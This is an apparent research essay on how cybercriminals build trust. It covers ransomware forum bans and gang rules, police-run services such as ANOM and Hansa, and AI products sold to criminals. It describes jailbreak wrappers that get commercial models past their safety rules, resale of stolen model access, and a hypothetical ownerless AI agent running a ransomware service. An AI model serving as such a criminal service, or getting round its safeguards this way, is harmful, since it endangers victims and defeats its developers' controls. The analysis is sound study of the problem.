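XSS announced its ban on 13 May, the day DarkSide lost its servers. Its administrator deleted threads advertising affiliate programmes or ransomware for rent or sale. He complained of "too much publicity" and called the word ransomware "dangerous and toxic". He also objected that Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, had been forced to make excuses abroad, according to Flashpoint's *DarkSide Ransomware Group Faces XSS Ban, Servers Seized* (2021). The Kremlin's opinion matters to criminals who depend on Russia not to arrest them.

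Dmitry Smilyanets, an analyst at Recorded Future, expected the gangs to move their advertising to Exploit, according to The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads*. Exploit banned ransomware ads the next day. Its administrators wrote that they were happy to host hackers and coders but that ransomware attracted too much attention. RaidForums, where newer groups built a reputation, did the same within hours.

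The bans covered very little beyond ransomware. Initial access brokers could still advertise, according to The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads*, so a ransomware group could find a seller on the forum and finish the deal in private. CrowdStrike saw fewer of these adverts in the following days, though. REvil and Avaddon stopped advertising and worked with the affiliates they already had. Two smaller groups, Ako and Everest, appear to have shut down because they had no existing affiliate network.

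DarkSide praised Exploit's ban. In November 2020 it had deposited 23 bitcoin on XSS as a guarantee to affiliates. The deposit was worth about $1.35 million at the bitcoin price when Colonial paid its ransom. *A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* (Dissent, 2021) describes the first claim on the deposit, by a hacker who wrote that his victim had paid but that DarkSide had lost the payment server before sending him his 80%. DarkSide did not contest the claim. The forum's administrator invited other unpaid affiliates to come forward and said he would divide the deposit among them in proportion to their losses.

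XSS could enforce a debt between criminals because it already held DarkSide's deposit when the dispute began. A group planning an exit scam would probably have tried to withdraw the deposit first. DarkSide's failure to do so makes its claim that its servers were seized somewhat more believable.

### Who can punish a breach

Ransomware groups commonly claim to have rules against attacking hospitals, critical infrastructure (the pipelines, power stations and other systems a country depends on) and anyone in the former Soviet states. The forums have their own rules about advertising and debts.

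| Rule | Who can punish a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No victims in the former Soviet states | Police where the attackers live, and operators | Arrest, loss of the account, free decryption for the victim |
| No hospitals | Operators | Free decryption for the victim, sometimes expulsion |
| No critical infrastructure | Operators | Refusal of permission, or expulsion |
| No ransomware adverts | Forum administrators | Deleted threads |
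| Pay your partners | Forum administrators | Payment from the deposit, a ban from the forum |

Breaking the first rule is most dangerous for attackers living in Russia, and operators build the rule into their software. DarkSide's ransomware was designed to avoid computers in most former Soviet countries. When this precaution fails, the operator may step in. Castaño and colleagues read the chats of two LockBit affiliates who had attacked a Russian organisation and a Russian-speaking victim. Both affiliates turned to LockBit's administrator, who offered free decryption and blamed an infiltrator. The decryption tool then failed, and in one case he claimed that somebody had altered the key by hand. LockBit also labelled one account in its records "ru target".

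Ransomware gangs have followed the rule against attacking hospitals much less consistently. Conti attacked Ireland's health service on 14 May 2021, the day of Exploit's ban. The service shut down its computer systems across the country, and hospitals cancelled appointments. Conti demanded about $20 million. Six days later it handed over a decryption tool for free but still threatened to publish patients' data. The leaked chats suggest that Conti's managers had few scruples about attacking hospitals. In October 2020 Target, the manager in charge of the offices, had written with satisfaction about the panic that attacks on more than 400 American clinics would cause.

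LockBit's written rules were more specific. They let affiliates steal data from any hospital but banned encrypting files where the damage might kill someone, as in a heart clinic or a maternity hospital. In December 2022 an affiliate encrypted systems at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. About two weeks later, LockBit apologised, supplied free decryption and claimed to have expelled the affiliate, who in fact carried on. The apology gave LockBit good publicity, and outsiders could not check the expulsion until police seized LockBit's records.

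ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, openly dropped the hospital rule after the FBI seized its leak site in December 2023 and gave hundreds of victims a way to decrypt their files. Its administrator said affiliates could now attack nuclear power stations as well, and kept only the ban on former Soviet targets. US agencies reported the following February that healthcare had become the most common sector among the victims on the leak site, probably because of the administrator's announcement. That same month an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. Pharmacies could not bill insurers, and Change's parent company paid $22 million. BlackCat then shut down in an exit scam without paying the affiliate.

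Criminals outside the established programmes sometimes back down when embarrassed. In September 2025 a group calling itself Radiant stole the records of about 8,000 children from Kido, a chain of nurseries, and published photographs of some of them. After public anger and a rebuke from another criminal group, it took the pictures down and apologised. British police soon arrested two 17-year-olds. Radiant had no established brand to protect and probably no safe country to live in, which may be why it gave way.

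Groups can also interpret the infrastructure rule however they like. BlackMatter, a ransomware programme that appeared in July 2021, promised to spare critical infrastructure, including pipelines. That September it attacked an American grain cooperative, which protested that it was part of the food supply. BlackMatter replied that the cooperative was too small to count as critical infrastructure.

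### Why criminals would restrain each other

The argument for restraint is that a shocking attack brings police action on criminals who had no part in it and made no money from it, which gives them a reason to stop it. Elliptic counted more than $90 million in ransoms paid to DarkSide since October 2020, or about $13 million a month. Colonial's $4.4 million ransom was about ten days' income, and DarkSide lost its whole programme over the attack.

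The affiliate's incentives were different. His share was worth about $3.7 million when Colonial paid, and he could use another operator's ransomware afterwards. If the police response cost a hundred affiliates $200,000 each, the total would be $20 million, but the affiliate who caused it would bear only $200,000 and would still come out far ahead if he could keep his share. The attack would look like a bad idea to him only if he expected the FBI to recover his coins, as it eventually did.

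Operators tried to solve this by taking the choice of target away from affiliates. REvil and Avaddon, like DarkSide, announced that affiliates needed permission before each attack. REvil wanted a description of the target, its website and its entry in a business database. Vetting gives the choice to the operator, who could lose the whole programme. But it takes time, and the operator can no longer claim to have known nothing about the victim.

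Operators have the same problem with one another, because a programme that ignores the rules gains affiliates from those that keep them. When DarkSide closed, REvil's spokesman wrote that he was delighted and was taking in affiliates from closed programmes. The Babuk group mocked its rivals for fleeing like rats and urged hackers to leave the public programmes altogether. Within three weeks REvil had attacked JBS, the world's largest meat producer, and taken $11 million. The attack may have complied with REvil's new rules, since JBS was neither a public body nor a charity, but it still drew the sort of attention the rules were meant to prevent.

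A group can also avoid blame by changing its name. Krebs on Security quoted the security firm Intel 471, which thought the operators were withdrawing from public attention and would return under new names. BlackMatter replaced DarkSide within three months, and BlackCat followed that November. The FBI later linked many of BlackCat's developers and money launderers to the two earlier names. If the same people ran all three programmes, they became somewhat more cautious after losing DarkSide in 2021 but still invited attacks on hospitals in 2023.

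The Russian government punishes attackers when it suits its interests. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of REvil at the request of the United States. An American official said one of them had carried out the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and cooperation stopped. The Russian cases that followed dealt mainly with payment-card fraud rather than the extortion of foreign companies. Attackers in Russia thus had much more reason to avoid Russian victims than American ones.

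BlackCat's reversal shows another weakness of such rules. Restraint makes sense if it keeps the police away, but the FBI had already seized the site, so the administrator had less to gain from sparing hospitals. He also wanted to keep his affiliates, and he could offer them a longer list of permitted targets. Police action against a programme may therefore make its remaining affiliates more dangerous for a while, a harm that the fall in a group's income does not reflect.

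The forums got little lasting protection from their ban either. French prosecutors opened an investigation into XSS in July 2021, less than two months after it banned ransomware, and police arrested its suspected administrator in Kyiv in July 2025. RAMP, a forum that opened in 2021 and welcomed ransomware groups, survived slightly longer, until the FBI seized it in January 2026, though two forums are too few to prove much. The bans also didn't end ransomware-as-a-service. Flashpoint attributes 87% of ransomware incidents in 2025 to it, according to Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity*.

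### What forum members think of AI agents

Forums have no known rule about services run by AI agents, and some already host AI products. Trellix, a security firm, found an advert on the forum DarkForums for APEX AI, which supposedly turns a target's name into a full ransomware attack plan. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists other AI tools for sale on English-language markets in 2026 but does not test the sellers' claims. Humans sell these tools, so the listings show only that forums allow the sale of AI products.

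Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, looked for signs of more autonomous AI use. They collected 97,895 forum threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, sorted them by topic with software and read more than 3,000 closely. Members hardly discussed using agents to run the logistics of crime, such as setting up servers or operating a booter. The researchers found no market for such services and no shared guides, both of which they would have expected if many people were using agents this way. A later sample, up to July 2026, contained some discussion of agents, mostly for dull maintenance and running bots.

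The absence of discussion is weak evidence about serious ransomware affiliates, because Hughes and colleagues studied mostly low-level forums and established criminals may keep a useful method to themselves. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covers invitation-only forums and reports 163 relevant conversations on 21 forums in the first seven months of 2025. Participants were curious about AI but worried about how well it works, how it would affect their business and whether using it might expose them. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports similar complaints about errors and invented functions in AI-written code.

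Members object most strongly to AI on the forums themselves. They complain about users who post chatbot text to build a reputation, and one wrote that "forums are inherently human". Some forum owners have nevertheless added official chatbots to revive interest, and members report that owners banned people who criticised them. One member said of a coding tool that he "wouldn't just let it loose" because he did not trust it and worried that it would make mistakes and use up his credits. None of these complaints is an objection in principle to dealing with an agent.

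### Could an AI agent keep the rules?

No forum has had to decide whether to admit an ownerless agent, so we can only infer how one would be received. The deposit system would suit one quite well, since XSS could pay DarkSide's creditors from its deposit without knowing who its members were, and could have done the same with an agent's deposit. DarkSide used interviews in Russian to keep out foreigners and investigators, but these would not keep out a language model.

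Publicity would be a greater obstacle. XSS banned ransomware because the press and governments were talking about it, and a ransomware service that no human controlled would get a lot of attention. If it hit a Russian hospital, the police would probably turn to the forum that had advertised it and the affiliates who had used it. Forum administrators would therefore have reason to demand a human guarantor or refuse the agent. But REvil quickly picked up DarkSide's affiliates, so another forum might well accept it.

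An agent could apply some of the rules better than a human affiliate does. It could take seconds to look up each victim's owner, country and line of business, which REvil's administrators asked for. But the affiliate who attacked Colonial probably knew that it was a pipeline company. He failed to foresee that Colonial would shut the pipeline down and that the government would treat the shutdown as an emergency. Checking only the victim's own sector would also miss suppliers to organisations that the rules protect, such as Change Healthcare, which supplied hospitals and pharmacies.

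One incident was enough to close DarkSide, so the number of attacks matters as much as the care taken over each. Suppose 5% of possible victims are off limits. A human affiliate who attacks 20 companies a year and fails to recognise one in ten forbidden targets would hit one about once in ten years. An agent that attacks 1,000 companies a year and fails to recognise one in fifty would hit one every year. The agent's error rate is a fifth of the human's, but it causes ten times as many incidents.

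## ANOM, Hansa and other criminal services run by police

DarkSide interviewed applicants partly to keep investigators out, but investigators may also run a criminal service themselves. The FBI helped build an encrypted phone company, ANOM, and let criminals sell its phones. Dutch police secretly took over the drug market Hansa while it was operating. Britain's National Crime Agency created fake booters that carried out no attacks. All three agencies also wanted criminals to distrust services that police were not running.

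### ANOM

A "hardened" phone sends encrypted messages to other phones of the same brand and does little else. Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, charged $1,500 to $2,000 for one with six months' service, and a buyer had to know an existing distributor. The company closed after its chief executive's arrest in March 2018. According to FBI agent Cheviron's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Search Warrant* (2021), the bureau has never identified a Phantom Secure customer who was not a criminal.

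The FBI then recruited someone who had sold phones for Phantom Secure and its rival Sky Global and was developing a new brand, ANOM. The source was facing charges and offered ANOM to the FBI in the hope of a shorter sentence. The FBI also paid the source $120,000, plus $59,508 in expenses.

The FBI and the Australian Federal Police built a master key into ANOM's encryption, which attached itself to each message without the user knowing. For phones outside the United States, a copy of every message went to a server that decrypted it and encrypted it again in the FBI's own code. A second server, owned by the FBI, then decrypted it. From October 2019, a third country copied that data under its own court order and sent it to the FBI three times a week. The FBI did not review messages from the 15 or so users in the United States, and left the Australian police to monitor those phones for threats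 to life.

In October 2018 the source offered the phones to three former Phantom Secure distributors with criminal contacts, mostly in Australia. They saw a chance to make a lot of money and agreed. About 50 phones went out in the first test, and Australian police found that every user was committing crimes. The phones spread by word of mouth, and growth was slow until the summer of 2019.

The FBI's main difficulty was making an unknown brand credible, so it got well-known criminals to popularise the phones, according to American University's *Operation Trojan Shield*. One was Hakan Ayik, then Australia's most wanted man. Another seller later admitted telling customers that ANOM was safer than rivals that police had recently infiltrated, according to 404 Media's *Sellers of Anom, the FBI's Secret Backdoored Phone, Plead Guilty*. These sellers did not know who was behind ANOM, so a customer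 who questioned them closely would have found nothing suspicious.

Police action against other brands sent customers to ANOM. Demand rose after European investigators announced the end of EncroChat in July 2020. ANOM had about 3,000 active users when US prosecutors charged Sky Global's chief executive in March 2021, and close to 9,000 two months later.

The ANOM operation ended on 7 June 2021, the day the third country's court order expired. More than 9,000 officers searched over 700 places and made more than 500 arrests in two days, bringing total arrests to 800, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*. Criminals had sold more than 12,000 phones to over 300 groups, and the FBI had catalogued 27 million messages. Police had also used the messages to deal with more than 150 threats to people's lives. Criminal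 Legal News puts the eventual number of arrests at about 1,200.

### Hansa

Hansa had 3,600 dealers at its height, mostly selling drugs. Almost everything known about the police takeover comes from two Dutch officers' account in WIRED's *Operation Bayonet*, and the American and German authorities did not comment on it. A security company had found one of the market's servers in the Netherlands. Dutch police copied it and the servers connected to it, and found both administrators' full names in old chat logs.

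German police arrested Hansa's two administrators on 20 June 2017, and the Dutch police moved the market to their own servers over the next three days. The administrators handed over their logins, and officers who had studied their old messages took turns impersonating them. Neither the users nor Hansa's four moderators seem to have noticed. Gert Ras, who led the Dutch unit, said that disputes between buyers and sellers were now settled more efficiently and that "everyone was very satisfied".

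The officers changed the site's code to record passwords and to copy messages before encrypting them, so they could often read buyers' home addresses. They also staged a fault that deleted the sellers' photographs. When sellers uploaded them again, the location data in the files exposed more than 50 dealers.

In early July the FBI shut down AlphaBay, a much larger market, without announcing it. Many of its users moved to Hansa, where new registrations eventually passed 5,000 a day, eight times the usual rate. The Dutch police closed registration for ten days because they had to report every sale to Europol and could not keep up with the paperwork for about 1,000 sales a day. The only product they banned was the opioid fentanyl. Ras defended allowing the other sales by arguing that they would have happened on another market.

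Police closed Hansa on 20 July, after running it for 27 days and overseeing about 27,000 transactions. They had some data on 420,000 users and at least 10,000 home addresses, but arrests came slowly. By early 2018 the Dutch had arrested a dozen leading sellers and one heavy buyer, and had visited about 50 other buyers at home. That March they arrested four people who had sold under the name Doug-heffernan, three of them while logged in to the dark web, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Vendor accounts of former Hansa drug dealers shut down for good* (2018).

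### Fake booters and a real phone network

The National Crime Agency's fake booters, sites that purported to offer DDoS attacks, were much simpler. People who registered got no attack tools, and officers collected their details. The agency revealed one of the sites in March 2023, and by then several thousand people had visited them. It refused to disclose how many it ran, so that customers "can't be sure who is actually behind them", according to its *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023). It planned to contact users in Britain and pass on the details of those abroad.

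EncroChat was a genuine business that police broke into, whereas the FBI had exploited ANOM from the beginning. The owners of a genuine service lose their business if police get in, so they have reason to look for intrusions and warn customers. Nobody at the top of ANOM would have done that. However, EncroChat's honest record in its early years would not have shown customers that police were later reading their messages.

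Hansa was a genuine criminal market until 20 June 2017, when police took it over and secretly ran it under the same names and with the same moderators. A long record is therefore less proof than it seems that a service is still genuine. Police also took over LockBit's panel, but they did so openly.

### Whether trust came back

Dutch officers had hoped to damage trust in dark-web markets generally. One way to check whether this worked is to follow the sellers, as van Wegberg and Verburgh did in *Lost in the Dream?* (2018). They took all 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the next market leader, in July and August 2017 and searched for each seller's username and PGP key, a code that sellers use to encrypt messages and prove their identity.

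The search linked 131 of the 220 sellers to AlphaBay, Hansa or both, with only 2% of the 220 coming from Hansa alone. The other 89 had no traceable history. Some were presumably beginners, but others may have successfully started afresh, since a few sellers had tried to and given themselves away, for example by reusing an email address. Starting afresh would mean losing their reputation, however. According to *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success* (2023), the sellers who keep their identity after a market closes are mainly successful ones, because their reputation is worth so much.

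Van Wegberg and Verburgh see a striking difference between the takedowns of Hansa and AlphaBay. But Hansa had less than a tenth as many sellers as AlphaBay, so few would have moved from it to another market anyway. Two-thirds of the 131 traceable sellers also kept both their username and their key. TNO, the Dutch research institute where both researchers worked, published an early version of these results, which the police cited as evidence of success. That version and the researchers' paper should not be counted as separate studies.

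Chua (2021), in *Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web*, used the value of a good reputation to sellers on Dream Market as a proxy for trust. The ordinary takedown of AlphaBay had no significant effect on trust, but the police's impersonation of Hansa's administrators eroded it significantly. This is better evidence for the officers' theory than the counts of sellers, because it separates the effects of the operation's two stages.

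Buyers' posts from the time are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) examines discussions on two Reddit forums. After AlphaBay disappeared, users recommended Hansa more than any other market. They liked its "multisig" payments, which need more than one party's approval and so make it harder for a market to steal customers' money. The police had disabled that protection. Some users thought Hansa's ban on fentanyl would make a police raid less likely.

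After the news about Hansa came out, users suspected that whichever market people recommended next would also be a trap. Yet in about 85% of the comments that stated an intention, the writer planned to keep trading, often only in small amounts or directly with a trusted seller. Before the news, only 9 of 132 comments on the subject had mentioned stopping, even temporarily. The share planning to stop therefore roughly doubled, from 7% to 15%, though people may not have done as they said.

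Dark web trade recovered before users' trust did. According to IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost*, there were rumours that police controlled Dream Market too, but its forum nearly doubled to almost 20,000 users in the first nine months of 2017. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that market closures, whether by police or in exit scams, reduced trading only temporarily. *The network of online stolen data markets* (2023) found that sellers of stolen data moved between sites in much the same pattern before and after a police operation.

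Buyers still react to news of police seizures. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found in *Deposits to Western DNMs fall by a third* that the number of weekly deposits to Western dark-web markets fell by about a third after police announced the seizure of Monopoly Market, a fairly obscure site. The figure covers only the following weeks. Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University told WIRED that he did not know whether the upheaval after the Hansa operation had lasted. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for ANOM's customers.

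### When the risk is worth taking

Suppose a criminal is thinking of buying a service from a stranger. Let *p* be the chance that the provider is really the police, *g* what the buyer gains if the provider is real, and *L* what he loses if it is not. On average, he comes out ahead when

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*

which is the same as *p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*). If he stands to gain $10,000 and lose $500,000, the limit is 10,000 / 510,000, or about 2%. At a 1% risk his expected gain is $9,900 and his expected loss $5,000, so he buys. At 5% the figures are $9,500 and $25,000, so he should not.

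The buyer's expected loss depends on how likely police are to act on what they learn. Some 12,000 ANOM phones led to about 1,200 arrests, or roughly one for every ten phones. At those odds, an expected loss of $500,000 would correspond to a punishment the buyer would pay $5 million to avoid. Hansa's ordinary buyers faced a much smaller risk, since police had 10,000 addresses and initially arrested one buyer. The formula also leaves out swindlers, who take the buyer's money but do not send him to prison.

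The limit varies a great deal between buyers. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Buyer | Gain | Loss | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager in Britain buying a DDoS attack, who dreads a police visit | $20 | $500 | 3.8% |
| Criminal within reach of arrest | $10,000 | $500,000 | 2.0% |
| Criminal in a country that will not extradite him, who would lose only his servers and some money | $10,000 | $20,000 | 33% |

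The National Crime Agency aimed its announcement at people like the teenager. By keeping the number of fake sites secret, it raised *p* for every booter, including those it didn't run.

### A provider that claims to be an AI

An anonymous provider that claims to be an AI agent would start at a disadvantage. Phantom Secure's distributors vetted customers through personal contacts or criminal reputation, and customers could ask about the distributor too. An agent has never been in prison and has no relatives or friends anyone could ask. Its customers would have to rely on its conduct and reputation, as dark-web buyers already do with sellers they never meet.

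Police could not recruit an AI agent with no owner by offering it a shorter sentence, the way they recruited ANOM's source. But customers could not check whether an agent had an owner. An officer could also claim to be an AI or use a language model to answer messages, so prompt, fluent replies at any hour would not rule out a police operation.

A signal lowers *p* only if a real provider is more likely to give it than the police are. Suppose the buyer starts with *p* at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9 that the provider is the police. His 2% limit is odds of about 1 to 50, so the signal would have to be about 5.6 times as likely to come from a real provider (50 / 9). Earlier operations show that most of the obvious signals fall short of that.

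| Signal | Could police copy it? |
|---|---|
| Good service | Yes. Hansa's users were satisfied with the officers' work. |
| Recommendations from known criminals | Yes. ANOM's sellers gave them sincerely. |
| A product that works | Often. The fake booters would have failed this test, but ANOM and Hansa worked. |
| Safeguards in the software | Yes. Officers disabled Hansa's without users noticing. |
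| A deposit held by a forum | Yes, for a price. The FBI spent about $180,000 on ANOM's source alone. |
| A long history under one name | Yes, by taking over the account. |
| Recent crimes that victims confirm | Only at great cost, or by taking over whoever committed them. |

A record of past crimes is hard for police to fake because they would have to commit the crimes. Officers running Hansa let users' drug deals go ahead but banned fentanyl, and ANOM's investigators stepped in when lives were at risk. The fake booters never attacked anyone. Ras's defence that the sales would have happened anyway would not apply to police who encrypted a company's files to impress customers, because the company would not otherwise have been harmed. Police could invent a victim, but a made-up company would have no customers complaining about the outage and no history for a suspicious buyer to look up.

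If police were only a twentieth as likely as a real provider to show such a record, the buyer's 10% estimate that the provider was police would fall to about 0.6%. But the record would prove only that somebody had committed the crimes. Police could have arrested that person and kept the account, or seized the server running the agent. A provider could also claim someone else's crimes. The record would have to be recent to count for much, and each new crime would give police more evidence and more reason to look for the provider. Customers who demanded such proof would also be rewarding attacks on people who had nothing to do with the sale.

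### Buyers who ignore the risk

The formula assumes that buyers think about *p*, and many seem not to. Booter customers, for example, rarely hide their internet addresses. In March 2021 an anonymous blog post warned that ANOM was sending data to unknown servers, according to AFP's *FBI phone app reaped secrets of global drug networks* (2021). The warning was broadly right, but ANOM's active users still tripled that spring. Buyers had just seen police break up two other phone networks, and many responded by switching to ANOM.

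Some of this behavior is less careless than it sounds. A drug trafficker cannot easily stop communicating, so he compares ANOM with other ways of sending messages, which may be no safer. Hansa's small buyers told each other that police would pursue sellers and people who bought to resell, and they were mostly right.

Experienced criminals can also limit the damage from a compromised service without working out who runs it. Cheviron describes traffickers who arranged shipments on ANOM and discussed the money on Ciphr or Sky, so that one compromised brand would not expose everything. They still revealed enough on ANOM for police to seize tonnes of cocaine. A provider claiming to be an AI, or a police force posing as one, could probably find customers as one supplier among several before anyone was sure who was behind it.

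## AI products sold to criminals since WormGPT

Criminals have been able to buy AI products since at least April 2023, when a seller on HackForums advertised one called CodeGPT. The two that became famous, WormGPT and FraudGPT, appeared that July. Their sellers promised chatbots that would write malicious code and phishing emails without refusing. WormGPT cost €109 a month and FraudGPT cost €90. Buyers had to worry about fraud as well as undercover police, and some paid for WormGPT but never received it.

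### What buyers got in 2023

Lin, Liao and colleagues made the first systematic study of this market in *Malla* (2024). They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 25 adverts for 14 services that used AI models to write malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. They also found 198 free chatbots that would do some of the same work on Poe and FlowGPT, two lawful websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on another company's model.

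The team obtained nine of the 14 services, two of them as free samples. DarkBERT's seller became suspicious when the team asked how well it worked, and refused to sell. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. Forum users had also reported scams involving WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD, so five of the 14 services showed signs of fraud.

Two cryptocurrency addresses used by WormGPT's seller received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or about $16,000 a month. Lumma's developer, by comparison, claimed enough subscribers to bring in at least $100,000 a month. Lin and colleagues considered the payments consistent with the WormGPT seller's prices, but the 57 payments in Ether averaged $27, far less than a month's subscription. Some of the money probably came from people who received nothing in return.

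To test quality, the researchers took 31 requests from screenshots in the sellers' adverts and gave each one to every service three times. They checked whether the code compiled into a runnable program and whether the phishing emails were readable and got past a spam filter.

| Service | Price | Code that compiled | Emails that passed | By March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 0% | Website gone |
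| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | Running |
| EscapeGPT | $65 a month | 67% | 25% | Website gone |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 67% | Underlying model retired |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 27% | Underlying model retired |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | 21% | 13% | Running |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | 65% | 13% | Underlying model retired |
| CodeGPT | 10 HackForums tokens | 29% | 0% | Running |
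| MakerGPT | 10 HackForums tokens | 11% | 0% | Running |

Price was a poor guide to quality. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, did better on both tests than BadGPT, which cost $120 a month. The researchers also asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. In a survey, 83 volunteers recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails, compared with 69% of older ones written by people.

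AI companies have long since replaced the models behind these results, so the results are a poor guide to what a criminal can get from an AI model today, but they are more informative about the sellers. Six of the nine services ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. Their sellers could probably have switched to another model, so the business may not have been worth the effort. Meanwhile, 24 of the 25 adverts stayed up.

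### Kriminal and other wrappers

Most of the services that Lin and colleagues tested were wrappers. A wrapper passes the customer's request to another company's model, together with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safety rules. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), most criminal AI services still work this way. FraudGPT has become a wrapper around commercial models, and today's products called WormGPT share no code with the original. Some of them pass requests to xAI's model Grok.

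The best evidence about a current wrapper is *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the security company ThreatDown's investigation of a service called Kriminal. Google indexes Kriminal's website, which offers a free tier and four paid plans. These range from $12.99 a month, with about 200 messages, to $99 a month, with about 1,800. Customers can also buy extras, such as a dossier on a person for under a dollar. Kriminal's sellers told a cybercrime network that the service was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

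ThreatDown read the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser and found a list of Kriminal's suppliers, with links to the pages where its operators top up their credit. Grok answers all ordinary chats. Requests for specialised tasks go to Meta's Llama and the French model Mistral Large through OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many models. Kriminal also offers Anthropic's Claude for long documents, at 15 cents a message, but the code does not show how the operators access it. When ThreatDown's researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it said it was Grok 4. This matches the code but is weak evidence by itself, because operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like.

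Kriminal also rents its hosting, web search and cryptocurrency checkout from lawful companies. It claims on its website to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight per user. At ten cents each, the price of a Grok message, those messages would have brought in $1,840. If the figures are right, most users tried the service only briefly.

ThreatDown thinks having so many suppliers protects Kriminal. Each supplier sees only its own part of the business, and police have no criminal hosting company to raid. Removing everything would take about a dozen separate complaints. But xAI could stop most of the service by closing one account. Kriminal's operators would then have to open another under a false name or switch to a different model, which their customers might not notice. Wrappers are therefore easy to interrupt but hard to shut down permanently, as long as their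 operators earn enough to keep replacing what they lose.

### Running a model without a supplier

A seller can avoid depending on an AI company by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. FreedomGPT did this in 2023 with an altered version of Llama, and it was one of the four services still running in March 2024.

Trellix's *Weaponized AI* describes a more recent example, the attack-planning tool APEX AI, which its seller advertised on DarkForums as software that buyers install themselves. No AI company can see what buyers ask it or ban their accounts, and it keeps working if the seller disappears. But buyers need suitable hardware, and the seller has less reason to expect regular payments.

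That may be why a probable successor, APEX-AI, is an online service for $100 a month. In an unusually modest Russian-language advert, its sellers wrote that the AI would work for customers "and not instead of" them, and that anyone hoping to get finished malware from a single request should look elsewhere. MessiahGPT costs from $8 a month, and its seller claims to have trained the model from scratch without any ethical limits. Trellix could not verify this. A seller charging $8 a month probably could not afford to train a capable model, so a modified open-weight model or a wrapper seems more likely.

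LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that criminal and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own AI models there, leaving the companies to pay for the computing power.

### The trade in stolen model access

Other criminals steal access to commercial models, a practice known as LLMjacking. They use the passwords, session cookies or API keys (codes that let a program use a model and bill an account for it) of companies that pay for AI.

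Google's security researchers reported in November 2026 that the trade in stolen AI access had split into two roles, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Some criminals break into companies and steal the access, while others run "LLM mixers", which pool stolen access from many victims and sell it to subscribers. This resembles the relationship between initial access brokers and ransomware affiliates, except that a mixer serves many customers at once with the same stolen access.

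Jet Night, one of the mixers, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable lawful subscription costs $100 to $250. A thief who supplied Jet Night used one victim's keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill. Google therefore believes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Kriminal charges by the message or caps the number of messages, as a business that pays its suppliers would have to.

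Prices vary widely with the product and the seller.

| Offer in 2026 | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Jet Night, unlimited use | About $60 a month | Help Net Security, from Google |
| Use of a model, sold by volume on Russian- and Chinese-language markets | $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) | SlashGear, from Google |
| Accounts with lawful AI companies | Up to 97% off | LB.ua, from Google |
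| CheapAI, which relays requests to commercial models | 65% below the official price | Trellix |
| Stolen Claude session cookies, bought in bulk for resale | $0.50 to $35 each | Trellix |

The price per million tokens comes from SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*. It covers both cheap and expensive models, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean a large discount. The last row shows what a dealer on the forum Exploit pays for stolen Claude cookies. The dealer's bot buys them at any hour, and the price depends on the subscription type and how much of its allowance is left. Trellix thinks some of these cookies come from infostealer logs, so a Lumma customer could have sold the same log to both a ransomware affiliate and an AI reseller.

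Stolen access does not last long. Jet Night's operators have announced several outages on Telegram, which Google attributes to victims cancelling their keys. A company is likely to notice a bill that reaches $100,000 in a day. Some sellers guarantee a free replacement for a blocked account, so they need a constant supply of new victims. An AI agent running on stolen access would face the same interruptions.

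Google expects criminals to prefer selling stolen access to AI models over cryptojacking, the use of hacked computers to create cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Cryptojacking uses up a victim's resources slowly, while stolen model access already has paying customers. The thieves earn less than their victims are billed, because resellers charge a fraction of the official price.

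### Ransomware kits built with Claude

Criminals can also use AI to make conventional products such as ransomware. Anthropic (2025) described a seller in Britain who had been offering ransomware on the dark-web forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled since at least January 2025. The seller appeared unable to write the encryption, hide the program from security software or fix faults without Claude, Anthropic's model.

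The ransomware program alone cost $400, or $800 with a control panel and tools for communicating with infected computers. A separate tool for hiding programs from antivirus products, which Conti's crypters did by hand, cost $1,200. The seller ran a dark-web shop and posted video demonstrations, while claiming that the products were only for education and research.

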